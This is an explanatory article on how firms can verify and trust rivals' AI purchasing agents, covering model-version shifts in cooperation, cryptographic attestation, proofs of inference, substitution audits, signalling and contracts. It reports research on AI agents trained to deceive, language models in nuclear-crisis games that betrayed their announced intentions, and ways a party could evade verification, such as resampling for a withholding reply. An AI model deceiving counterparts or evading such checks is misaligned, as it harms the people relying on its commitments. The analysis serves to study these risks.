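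In Avalon, a game where hidden spies try to sabotage a team, agents trained this way won up to 56 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning and 24 percent for a method that always rewards deception. In a visually complex rescue game, the best version won 20.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.1 percent, but the standard error was nearly 14 points. Looking further ahead lowered its win rate to 6.6 percent. In a coin-collecting game, any gain was well within the error. The agents also trained alongside the opponents they were tested on, so it is unknown whether the method would deceive unfamiliar opponents. For purchasing agents, this is more a future risk than a present one. An agent trained this way would treat its payment record as a way to influence its customers' beliefs.

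### What training does to cooperation

The value q = 0.5 is invented, but experiments that compare related models give some idea of how much a new version can differ from the old one. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested models from four developers, with and without built-in reasoning, 100 times each in one-shot games. In the public goods game, players choose whether to pay into a pot that is doubled and shared equally.

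| Developer | Models compared | Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, then o1 | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, then its Thinking version | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3, then R1 | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then with extended thinking | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |

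When o1 observed one player cheating another, it also punished less often than GPT-4o, paying to penalize the cheater 59 percent of the time compared with 98 percent. Reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment in the DeepSeek and Claude models. A customer that relied on GPT-4o's record would therefore have misjudged how likely o1 was to cooperate and how likely it was to retaliate.

An agent's cooperation can also change without retraining. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through 15 reasoning steps before deciding, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 percent with the same weights. A firm could produce much of this change by altering a prompt. Rates from one-shot games also don't show how a model would treat a regular supplier. In Li and Shirado's ten-round version, groups of four o1 models cooperated only about 20 percent of the time, but the researchers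 told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, cite both papers but find that whether a model reasons no longer predicts whether it cooperates. In their one-shot games, newer models nearly always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, but did not test this. Repeating the game restored much of the cooperation. They also note that developers can fine-tune models towards moral decisions, but a counterpart can't rely on developers doing so.

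*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison of training stages. It tested seven families of small open models after initial training on text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, average cooperation fell from about 54 percent after the first stage to 14 percent after the second and 10 percent after the third. The 54 percent may reflect near-random choice rather than goodwill, since it is close to half and hardly changed with the payoffs.

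Seeing a longer record also reduced cooperation more at the later stages. When Liu and colleagues let the models see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, cooperation across six games fell by about 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third. A valve maker that gives its retrained agent the full history of a relationship may therefore make the agent less cooperative.

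A quick test after an update can also mislead. In the one-shot public goods game, models at the third stage cooperated about 9 points more than those at the second. In repeated play, that difference disappeared on average, and results varied widely between model families. Further training doesn't always reduce cooperation. In one family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a late round of instruction-following training raised it again.

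### Can the developer's name replace the version's record?

A customer that doesn't know a new version might rely on the reputation of the company that trained it. In Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, this would have worked for Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose paired models behaved alike, but failed badly for OpenAI and Google. The Anthropic result is weak support, because the pair was a single model with and without extended thinking. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly defected. The instructions in those games told each model to maximise its own points, so the change may come from the prompt rather than training. A customer that can't see the prompt or the training would misjudge the model in either case.

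A developer's reputation is better used to estimate q. Suppose a developer has released four versions and all four were cooperative. If the pump maker initially considered every value of q equally likely, it should now put the chance that the fifth is cooperative at 5/6, or 83 percent. The thousands of good payments each version made don't raise this estimate, because each version counts as only one observation of the developer. Those four observations may also be weak evidence about the fifth version if the developer has changed its training method.

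This estimate can shorten a trial period. If the pump maker starts out 50 percent sure of a new version, it needs five on-time payments in a row to become 95 percent sure, but only two if it starts out 83 percent sure.

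## How can a rival know which agent is acting behind prompts and tools?

Even if the pump maker knew which model the valve maker's agent runs on, it could not tell how the agent would respond to a late payment. The agent also has instructions, a memory and payment tools, and a manager may be able to overrule it. Together with the model, these produce its effective policy, the behaviour the pump maker has to deal with. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore distinguish a model from an agent instance, which is the model as set up for one user with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of one model can behave differently and may deserve different treatment.

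### The same model under two prompts

Suppose two divisions of the valve maker use the same model to deal with suppliers. Each has written its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before any message and that outsiders normally can't see.

- The industrial division tells its agent to pay on time and to answer each late payment with one of its own. The agent has a payment tool, but a manager has to approve any decision to withhold.
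- The marine division tells its agent to protect the firm's cash and to threaten late payment whenever a supplier pays late. The agent has no payment tool, and nobody reviews its messages. The accounting software pays every invoice on the due date.

The marine agent can't withhold anything, so in practice it always cooperates on payments. A supplier can ignore its threats and pay late every month without losing anything, even though a supplier that read both prompts would probably expect the marine agent to be tougher.

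The industrial agent's instructions describe Tit-for-Tat. If the manager wants to keep suppliers happy and rejects half of the agent's requests to withhold, the effective policy is Generous Tit-for-Tat with f = 1/2. At d = 0.9, a rival gains by defecting once f exceeds about 0.26, so the pump maker could expect 33.4 points from withholding every other month, compared with 30 from steady cooperation. The approval step, probably meant as a safeguard, would then remove the deterrent against withholding.

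Other hidden features could change the industrial agent's behaviour too.

| Hidden feature | Effect on the industrial agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A memory reset every month | It never sees last month's late payment, so it never asks to retaliate | Ability to retaliate |
| A payment limit of $50,000 | It pays small invoices on time and misses larger ones | Ability to cooperate |
| A payment tool that fails 5 percent of the time | Some payments it ordered arrive late | Ability to cooperate |
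| An instruction to save cash in December | It withholds in December whatever the supplier did | Willingness to cooperate |

The pump maker's response should depend on whether the agent was unwilling or unable to pay. Retaliation can influence an agent that chose to withhold payment, but not one that couldn't pay. If the agent misses a $60,000 invoice because of its payment limit, the pump maker would do better to send two invoices for $30,000 each.

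The two divisions are invented, and the size of such effects in real firms is unknown. But in Li and Shirado's experiment with GPT-4o, extra reasoning steps alone sharply reduced cooperation.

### Identifiers and responsible owners

An agent identifier is, at minimum, a unique label for one agent instance. Chan and colleagues note that it needs a cryptographic scheme to stop other agents from copying it, and that it could also carry information such as certificates. With an identifier, the pump maker can tell that it is dealing with the same instance as in March and can look up that instance's record with other customers. If the agent splits a job among sub-agents, the identifier can also link them to the original.

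Identity binding connects an agent to a person or company. Chan and colleagues describe first authenticating the legal identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when needed, for example for legal action. The pump maker can use the binding to find out whom it can pursue for an unpaid invoice.

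Binding also makes retaliation possible. If the valve maker could retire an agent after each defection and return under a new name, every dealing would look like the first. The pump maker would have nobody to punish, so the prospect of another round would not deter the valve maker from defecting.

Neither measure keeps the agent's effective policy from changing. The valve maker could keep its company name and the agent's identifier while it rewrites the prompt or lowers the payment limit. A certifier could fill part of this gap by vouching for which tools the agent has or how much human oversight it gets, but the customer would then have to trust the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. They cite evidence that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without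 its certificate.

### Fixing a prompt or model in advance

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces it. The valve maker can use this to commit itself to a prompt without showing it:

1. In January, it adds a long random number to the prompt, computes the hash and sends the hash to the pump maker.
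2. In June, after a dispute, it hands over the prompt and the random number.
3. The pump maker recomputes the hash. If the strings match, the prompt is the one from January.

The random number keeps the pump maker from guessing the prompt. Without it, if the prompt were a standard template with a blank for the highest acceptable price, the pump maker could hash the template with every price from $1 to $1,000 and see which hash matched.

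The same method works for model weights and takes little computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to the full record of a computation by Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, took 5.8 milliseconds.

The pump maker has to trust the hash function and know when it received the hash. The main weakness is that the hash doesn't prove that the agent uses the committed file. The valve maker could commit to a friendly prompt in January and run a different one in February.

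Li (2025), in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, proposes to narrow this gap with signed logs. Under the protocol, TrustTrack, an agent declares its operating limits in a document, puts a hash of the document on a shared ledger, and signs a record of each action with a reference to the document. Li does not evaluate the design. A signature would stop the valve maker from changing or disowning a log entry later, but the entry could have been false from the start. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that a signed receipt comes from the party that might be cheating.

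### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software or model is running on a machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. In outline, the chip hashes the software and weights as it loads them. The pump maker sends a new random number, which stops the valve maker from replaying an old answer. The chip signs that number and the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The pump maker checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

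Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured the slowdown for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by less than 3 percent, from 971 to 943 tokens (word fragments) per second. With a single request, it fell by 15 percent. Either slowdown would be minor for a purchasing agent.

However, Cai and colleagues note that the method requires trust in the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. The pump maker also needs software it can inspect and a reliable source for the hash of the right model. Song adds that the customer depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing. The risk is greater if the valve maker hosts its own agent, because the firm with a reason to cheat then has the chip on its premises.

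Attestation covers only what the protected area contains. It can cover the system prompt if the software loads the prompt there and measures it. But the manager, the bank and often the payment system are outside that area, so an attested agent could order a payment that the manager then cancels.

### Proofs that a model produced an output

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the customer doesn't have to trust the hardware manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights. For each answer, it then generates a proof from the record of the computation, and the customer checks that proof against the commitment, the input and the answer. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights except that they produced that answer from that input. The customer must still trust the cryptography and the software that implements it.

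These proofs used to be far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes for each token from a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as it takes to compute the same tokens. Proofs for smaller models no longer need a graphics processor. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 57.1 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor for a model with 0.27 billion parameters.

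Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights. It handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. It proves about 111 tokens per second in batches on one H100, but by default each proof checks only one generated token.

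*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes proof systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure that cannot simply replace ordinary high-volume serving. This limitation matters less in the payment game, because an agent that makes one decision a month could easily wait a minute and a half and spend a few cents to prove it.

Randomness is a more serious problem. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same model might pay in one run and withhold in the next. If it withholds in 5 percent of runs, a valve maker that can repeat the run 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one reply that withholds. It could then submit a valid proof for that reply. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the customer supplies. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check sampling.

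The proof also applies to a slightly different model from the one people normally use, because Sable requires a version that computes entirely in whole numbers. When both versions choose their most likely next token, they agree at 86.3 percent of positions, so evidence about how the ordinary version treats its partners may not carry over exactly. As with attestation, a proof that the agent wrote "pay the invoice" does not show that the payment was made.

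### Testing for a substituted model

Most providers offer none of this evidence, so researchers have developed tests that use only a model's answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints (access points for particular models) from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed an identity check based on the model's characteristic answers. These resellers don't represent the whole market. Zhang and colleagues stress that a match supports a claimed identity but doesn't prove it, and that a reseller that passes once may switch models later.

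The basic test is to compare the provider's answers with the claimed model's and check whether both could have come from the same source. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that uses a substitute only some of the time, and recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic so that the provider can't recognize them and send them to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues found that an earlier test did no better than chance when 20 percent of the answers came from a compressed copy of the model. Asking the model for its name worked even less well, because a system prompt could tell it to give a different one.

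*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, such as how much randomness the provider allows, then counts the answers that are still very unusual. One audit takes 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. When a substitute wrote 10 percent of the answers, the test caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. For each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm in at most 7 percent of audits.

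The test can miss old versions of a model. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a provider answers a tenth of its requests with the previous release. If an outside company hosts that release, the test detects it 69 percent of the time on long answers, so a pass lowers the customer's estimate to about 7 percent. If the release runs on the developer's own platform, the test almost never detects it, and a pass leaves the estimate at 20 percent.

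The test also requires the claimed model's weights. *KBF* (2026) avoids this by comparing the suspect service with the developer's official one on questions near the edge of what the model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 percent.

For the pump maker, hidden prompts are the bigger obstacle. Mei and colleagues tested one endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, and their test flagged it in 79 to 99 percent of audits. Almost every purchasing agent has such a prompt, so the pump maker could hardly tell a substituted model from a genuine one with private instructions. The valve maker can make better use of these tests by checking whether its own supplier delivers the model it pays for.

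### A known agent can still have an unknown disposition

These checks help establish which system acted, but they don't show whether that system is disposed to cooperate. Suppose the pump maker receives a flawless attestation of both the weights and the prompt every month. After 24 months in which both sides paid, it knows that one unchanged system made all 24 payments. It can't tell whether that system would retaliate, because neither side has defected.

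Identifying the agent lets a rival keep relying on old evidence about it. If the agent can be updated without notice, a good record counts for less each month. Monthly attestation that the agent is unchanged would prevent that loss for as long as it stayed the same.

Attestation also lets customers combine their experience. The agent's response to another supplier's late payment can replace a probe only if the same policy applies to both customers. Matching attestations of the weights and prompt would be evidence that it does. The valve maker could still give the agent a different memory or payment limit for each supplier, so the attestations would have to cover those too.

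If the weights are public and the valve maker reveals the prompt, the pump maker can also test its own copy of the agent in situations that have not yet arisen.

### Proving something without revealing the prompt

Firms have good reasons not to publish all this. If the valve maker's prompt allows the agent to pay up to $42 per pump, a pump maker that reads it will ask for $42. A developer that released its weights would give away its main product. Chan and colleagues also warn that identifiers could help attackers find valuable agents.

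Selective proofs partly answer this objection. Li suggests using Merkle proofs to disclose individual log entries, and the same technique works for a prompt. The valve maker hashes each clause separately, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and publishes that hash. If the prompt has eight clauses, the valve maker can later reveal one clause and three of the other hashes. The pump maker can then confirm that the clause belongs to the committed prompt without seeing the other seven.

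But a hidden clause might cancel the visible one. For example, the visible clause might promise payment on the due date while a hidden one makes an exception for December. It is safer to agree on a public template in which only certain numbers, such as the price limit, are secret. The valve maker then proves that its prompt follows the template, and no hidden number can reverse the promise to pay.

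Song's system, FlashProve-Next, extends secrecy to the whole computation. The provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words, then proves that an answer came from that configuration without revealing any of it. To save time, the proof checks only a random sample of the steps. Song acknowledges that at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching a provider that saves money with a cheaper model, but a payment decision can depend on a single word, and a valve maker that changed only "pay" to "withhold" would stay far below the limit. Reducing the tolerance from one half to one tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and it could still miss a single changed word.

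FlashProve-Next also does not verify what external tools report, so a false message from the payment system would go undetected. It is a single-author preprint. Its most complete proof so far took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song also leaves unresolved part of the argument that the newest version reveals nothing.

Even a perfect selective proof reveals the fact it proves. Suppose the valve maker offers to prove whether its agent's payment limit would cover any given invoice. A pump maker that knows only that the limit is below $100,000 could ask about $50,000, then $25,000 or $75,000 depending on the answer. After ten questions, it would know the limit to within about $100. The valve maker can prevent this by agreeing in advance to answer only for orders the pump maker has actually placed.

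## When should a rival believe a promise or a threat?

The pump maker can also ask the valve maker's agent whether it will pay next month, and the agent will presumably say yes. Game theorists call such an answer cheap talk, meaning a statement that costs nothing to make, binds nobody and can't be checked at the time. How much the pump maker can learn from the answer depends on which other agents would also have said yes.

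Suppose the two agents have to agree on a day for exchanging invoices, and both lose time if they pick different days. If the valve maker's agent names the 15th, the pump maker can believe it, because an agent that planned to use another day would gain nothing by naming the 15th. But the pump maker learns nothing from a promise to pay on time, because an agent benefits from being believed whether it plans to pay or to withhold. An agent that withholds gets 5 points from a trusting partner and 1 from a wary one. Both kinds of agent therefore make the same promise, and under Bayes' rule the pump maker's belief doesn't change. Tewolde and colleagues don't count cheap talk as a mechanism for cooperation in single-round dilemmas, because defection stays dominant whatever the players tell each other.

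Rivals' interests often overlap only in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a vague statement can then be believable when a precise one isn't. Suppose the valve maker needs an extension of anywhere from 0 to 60 days, with every length equally likely. The pump maker wants to grant exactly what is needed, but the valve maker wants 6 days more than it needs. If the pump maker believed precise requests, the valve maker would add 6 days to each.

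But the pump maker can offer a choice between a "short" extension of 9 days and a "long" one of 39. A valve maker that needs 18 days would like 24, which is 15 days from either offer. One that needs less will honestly ask for the short extension, and one that needs more will ask for the long one. The offers also suit the pump maker, because 9 and 39 days are the average needs of the two groups. If the valve maker wanted at least 15 days more than it needed, its requests would contain no information, even with only these two options.

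### What a signal has to cost

The pump maker learns more from a promise if an exploitative agent would lose too much by making it. A costly signal separates cooperative agents from exploitative ones when a cooperative agent gains more from being believed than it loses by sending the signal, and an exploitative agent gains less than it loses.

Suppose a pump maker plays Tit-for-Tat if it believes the valve maker's signal. If it doesn't, both firms withhold every month. Being believed then raises a cooperative valve maker's payoff from 1 to 3 a month, a total gain of 2/(1 − d), or 20 points at d = 0.9. A valve maker that always defects gains only 4 points, because it gets 5 instead of 1 in the first month and 1 a month after that whether or not it is believed. A one-off fee of between 4 and 20 points, such as the price of a certificate, therefore separates the two types, since only the cooperator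 gains by paying it. At d = 0.6, when the relationship is shorter, the range shrinks to between 4 and 5. At d = 0.5 it disappears, because both types gain 4 points from being believed.

A deposit works in short relationships too, because only a defector loses it. Suppose the valve maker places 6 points in an account and forfeits them if it pays late. An agent that always defects would lose 6 points to gain 4, so its owner won't post the deposit. An agent that pays on time gets the deposit back and bears only the cost of having it tied up, which is about 0.6 points over ten months at 1 percent a month.

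A smaller deposit can change an agent's behaviour without revealing its type. With 3 points at stake, a payoff-maximiser in the last month of a contract would pay, because withholding would earn it 5 − 3 = 2 points instead of 3. But an owner whose agent always defects would also post the deposit, because the owner would still come out 1 point ahead.

Accidents make deposits riskier for honest agents. If 5 percent of payments fail by accident and any late payment forfeits the deposit, a well-meaning agent at d = 0.9 has a 34 percent chance of losing it at some point. The expected loss on a 6-point deposit is about 2 points, which is still worth accepting for a gain of nearly 20. Excusing the first late payment would reduce this loss, but it would also let an exploiter defect once without losing the deposit.

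The pump maker shouldn't hold the deposit, because it would profit from claiming that a payment was late. With escrow, a third party holds the money and releases it under rules both sides have accepted. The pump maker no longer has to trust the valve maker's agent, but both firms have to trust the escrow holder to observe payments correctly and favour neither side.

Like a record of on-time payments, a deposit contains no evidence about whether the agent would retaliate.

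### What language models announce before they act

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, compared what language models announced with what they then did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only written descriptions of them.

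| Model | Action matched announcement | Action went further | Action fell short | Rivals' ratings: "highly credible" | Rivals' ratings: not credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% | 21% |

Rivals seem to have judged these records sensibly, since they gave Gemini far lower ratings than the two more consistent models. But an action counted as matching the announcement if it came within 50 points of it, which is a loose standard at the bottom of the scale. Announcing limited sanctions (20 points) and then ordering artillery exchanges and air strikes (60 points) counted as a match. Most of the nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so going one step beyond the announcement usually did not.

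Payne found that Claude built trust when little was at stake and betrayed it when much was. Of Claude's actions below 200 points, 84 percent matched the announcement, while 70 percent of those between 200 and 500 went further than announced. Part of this pattern may come from grouping the turns by the action Claude took, because the most aggressive actions in any erratic record will tend to be ones that exceeded their announcements. A rival would want to know how often a severe action followed a mild announcement. Payne's percentages imply that Claude followed an announcement below 200 points with an action above 200 at most about one time in five. That is much less than 70 percent, but still alarming when the action may be a nuclear strike.

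A rival that relies on an opponent's past bluffs can misjudge its next threat, as Gemini did in one game against GPT-5.2. In turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only conventional operations. Gemini noted GPT-5.2's habit of saying one thing and doing another, and forecast an all-out conventional attack for turn 19, just before the game's deadline. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into full strategic war. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, but its announcement in turn 19 was accurate. Gemini mistakenly treated bluffing as a fixed habit, although the deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

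Threats seldom worked in these games. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Payne doesn't compare this with how often they de-escalated when they hadn't been threatened. The rules also discouraged backing down, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory and the instructions warned that weakness would be disastrous. No model chose any of the eight concession options.

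Payne also argues that high mutual credibility can accelerate conflict. Two copies of Claude rated each other as credible and crossed into nuclear options by turn 4. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, but they reached nuclear signalling in turn 6 and went no further in 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached nuclear options in turn 1. Each pair played only one game, so the results can't isolate the effect of credibility. Rivals' beliefs about an agent's intentions seem to matter more. In games without a deadline, rivals believed that GPT-5.2 would show restraint, and they escalated against it, much as a payoff-maximiser defects against an unconditional cooperator.

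The design also limits what the games can show about promises. According to Payne's appendix, a model saw its rival's announcement only in the following turn, together with the rival's action, although another passage describes announcements as a way to communicate within a turn. If the appendix is right, no model had to decide whether to believe a promise about a move it had not yet seen. The models' instructions also described the leaders' personalities, including that one was unpredictable, so some of the erratic behaviour may be role-play. Twenty-one games with imaginary victims are weak evidence about how an agent would handle a real crisis, and even weaker evidence about how it would handle a dispute over an unpaid invoice.

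### Promises that somebody enforces

A commitment is a restriction on one's future moves that others have reason to believe will hold. A firm can't create one just by training its agent to keep promises, because it can retrain the agent. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) puts it, "a leader that can be retrained is not committed." The restriction has to come from something the firm can't change alone.

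A contract can do this by transferring money between the firms. Suppose the two firms agree that if one withholds while the other pays, the one that withheld owes the other 3 points. Withholding from a firm that pays now earns 5 − 3 = 2 points instead of 5, and paying a firm that withholds earns 0 + 3 = 3 instead of 0. Paying on time is now the best move whatever the other firm does, as it would be with any transfer above 2 points.

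A mediator acts for the firms that delegate to it, under rules that everyone can read. If both firms delegate, it pays for both. If only one does, it withholds for that firm, as a cautious firm would have done anyway. When the other firm delegates, a firm gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. Delegating is therefore never worse than withholding.

In these arrangements, each firm needs to know only that someone can observe the payments and will enforce the rules, not the other firm's policy.

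Tewolde and colleagues tested how well language models use such devices in a benchmark called *CoopEval*. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who may keep the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price, and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense.

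The researchers had every combination of models play three times. They then added one of four mechanisms:

- Repetition: the players meet the same partner again, with an 80 percent continuation probability, and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: partners change every round, and each player sees its partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of the players its partner had faced.
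- Mediation: each player proposes a mediator, the players vote, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner.
- Contract: each player proposes a set of payments that depend on everyone's moves. The players vote, and each then decides whether to accept the winning contract.

The table shows the average percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the six models achieved, calculated from their payoffs. Zero means that everyone defected, and 100 means that everyone cooperated.

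| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

These scores measure payoffs, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game they equal the cooperation rate, because each cooperative move adds the same amount to the total payoff. In the trust game, the total depends only on whether the first player invests, so a high score doesn't show that the second player shared the proceeds.

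Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium if the horizon is long enough and, for reputation, if players see the fuller record. The large differences between mechanisms therefore come from how the models used them. Contracts seem to have worked better than mediation because the models could use them more easily. Usually at least one proposed contract won everyone's approval, and all players then accepted the winning contract even more often. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have helped them.

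In the simpler games, the models also mostly proposed contracts that made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other player did. This was true of 81 percent of proposals in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94 percent in the public goods game. In the trust game, most models managed this only 50 to 67 percent of the time.

A contract can produce cooperation and still leave one side worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. The error on Claude's figure is large (0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts. An agent should therefore check how much it would lose under a promise, as well as whether the promise will be kept.

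The models cooperated much less when partners changed, achieving 32 percent of the possible gain with visible records and 23 percent with the fuller records, compared with 59 percent with a fixed partner. They did worse with the fuller records even though these let a player distinguish a partner who cheated from one who punished a cheat. The models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. So the valve maker can't assume that treating one customer well will lead another customer's agent to trust it.

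Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. After 1,000 steps, repetition, mediation and contracts all reached at least 99 percent of the possible gain, while play without a mechanism fell to 2 percent. The calculation reuses the recorded match-ups, so it assumes the models themselves don't change. The experiment also makes enforcement free and perfect, so nobody could break a contract, dispute what had happened or bribe the mediator.

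### Commitments that agents learn to make

In *CoopEval*, the models receive an explanation of the mechanism and reason about it. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, had much simpler agents learn to commit by trial and error. They define a Markov Commitment Game, in which each round has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes its own next move.
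2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the proposed moves. If anyone declines, all the agents choose freely.

In the payment game, both agents could propose to pay and then commit. Neither takes a risk by committing, because the commitment isn't binding until both have accepted it. A one-sided promise wouldn't help, because if only the valve maker bound itself to pay, the pump maker would do best in a single round by withholding.

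An agent in this game has to learn what to propose, when to commit and how to act without an agreement. Zhu and colleagues' training method accounts for how a proposal changes the other agents' willingness to commit. An optional term penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no deal. The penalty helps agents find good agreements, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium and they could get stuck there.

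In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents almost always proposed and committed to mutual cooperation, and almost always defected without an agreement. They also rejected deals in which they would cooperate while the other side defected. Agents trained independently ended up defecting. So did agents trained to offer each other payments, apparently because they never found a contract that everyone would accept. Tewolde and colleagues' language models did find such contracts in the same kind of game, perhaps because they could reason about a contract before proposing it.

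Zhu and colleagues also tried a game in which no single-round agreement benefits both sides. If one player gives way, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns giving way, which earns each an average of half a point a round instead of nothing. In a public goods game, agreement rates stayed above 99 percent with up to ten players.

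These agents reveal only their next moves, so each can keep the rest of its policy private. But they trained together on the same games used to test them, and the environment enforced every agreement. A purchasing agent would need a bank or an escrow service to enforce its agreements, and it still would not know what its rival would do in a month when they had no agreement.

### Disclosing information on conditions

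Even when agents can make enforceable moves, they may still fail to agree if one of them has private information. Suppose a valve is worth $42 to the pump maker, and the valve maker's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be $30 or $40, but only the valve maker knows which. A sale could benefit both in either case. But the pump maker's best offer is $30, which earns it $12 half of the time, while an offer of $40 would earn it only $2 every time. Half of the possible sales therefore fail because the valve maker won't accept less than $40.

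The valve maker could prevent this by revealing its lowest price, but the pump maker would then offer exactly that price and keep the whole gain. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let each agent make its disclosure depend on the other's commitment. The valve maker's agent could reveal its lowest price only to an agent that is bound to pay 50 cents above it. Every sale would go through. The pump maker's average gain would rise from $6 to $6.50, and the valve maker would earn 50 cents instead of nothing.

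DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games in which agents can disclose private information and make commitments that depend on each other. It shows that, under certain conditions, agents can reach outcomes that waste nothing, given what each privately knows, without a mediator. The disclosure must be verifiable, because otherwise a valve maker that would accept $30 would claim its minimum was $40. Each agent must also be able to check what the other has committed to, for instance by reading its code. Zhu and colleagues object that revealing source code may be impractical and that commitments that depend on each other can become infinitely long.

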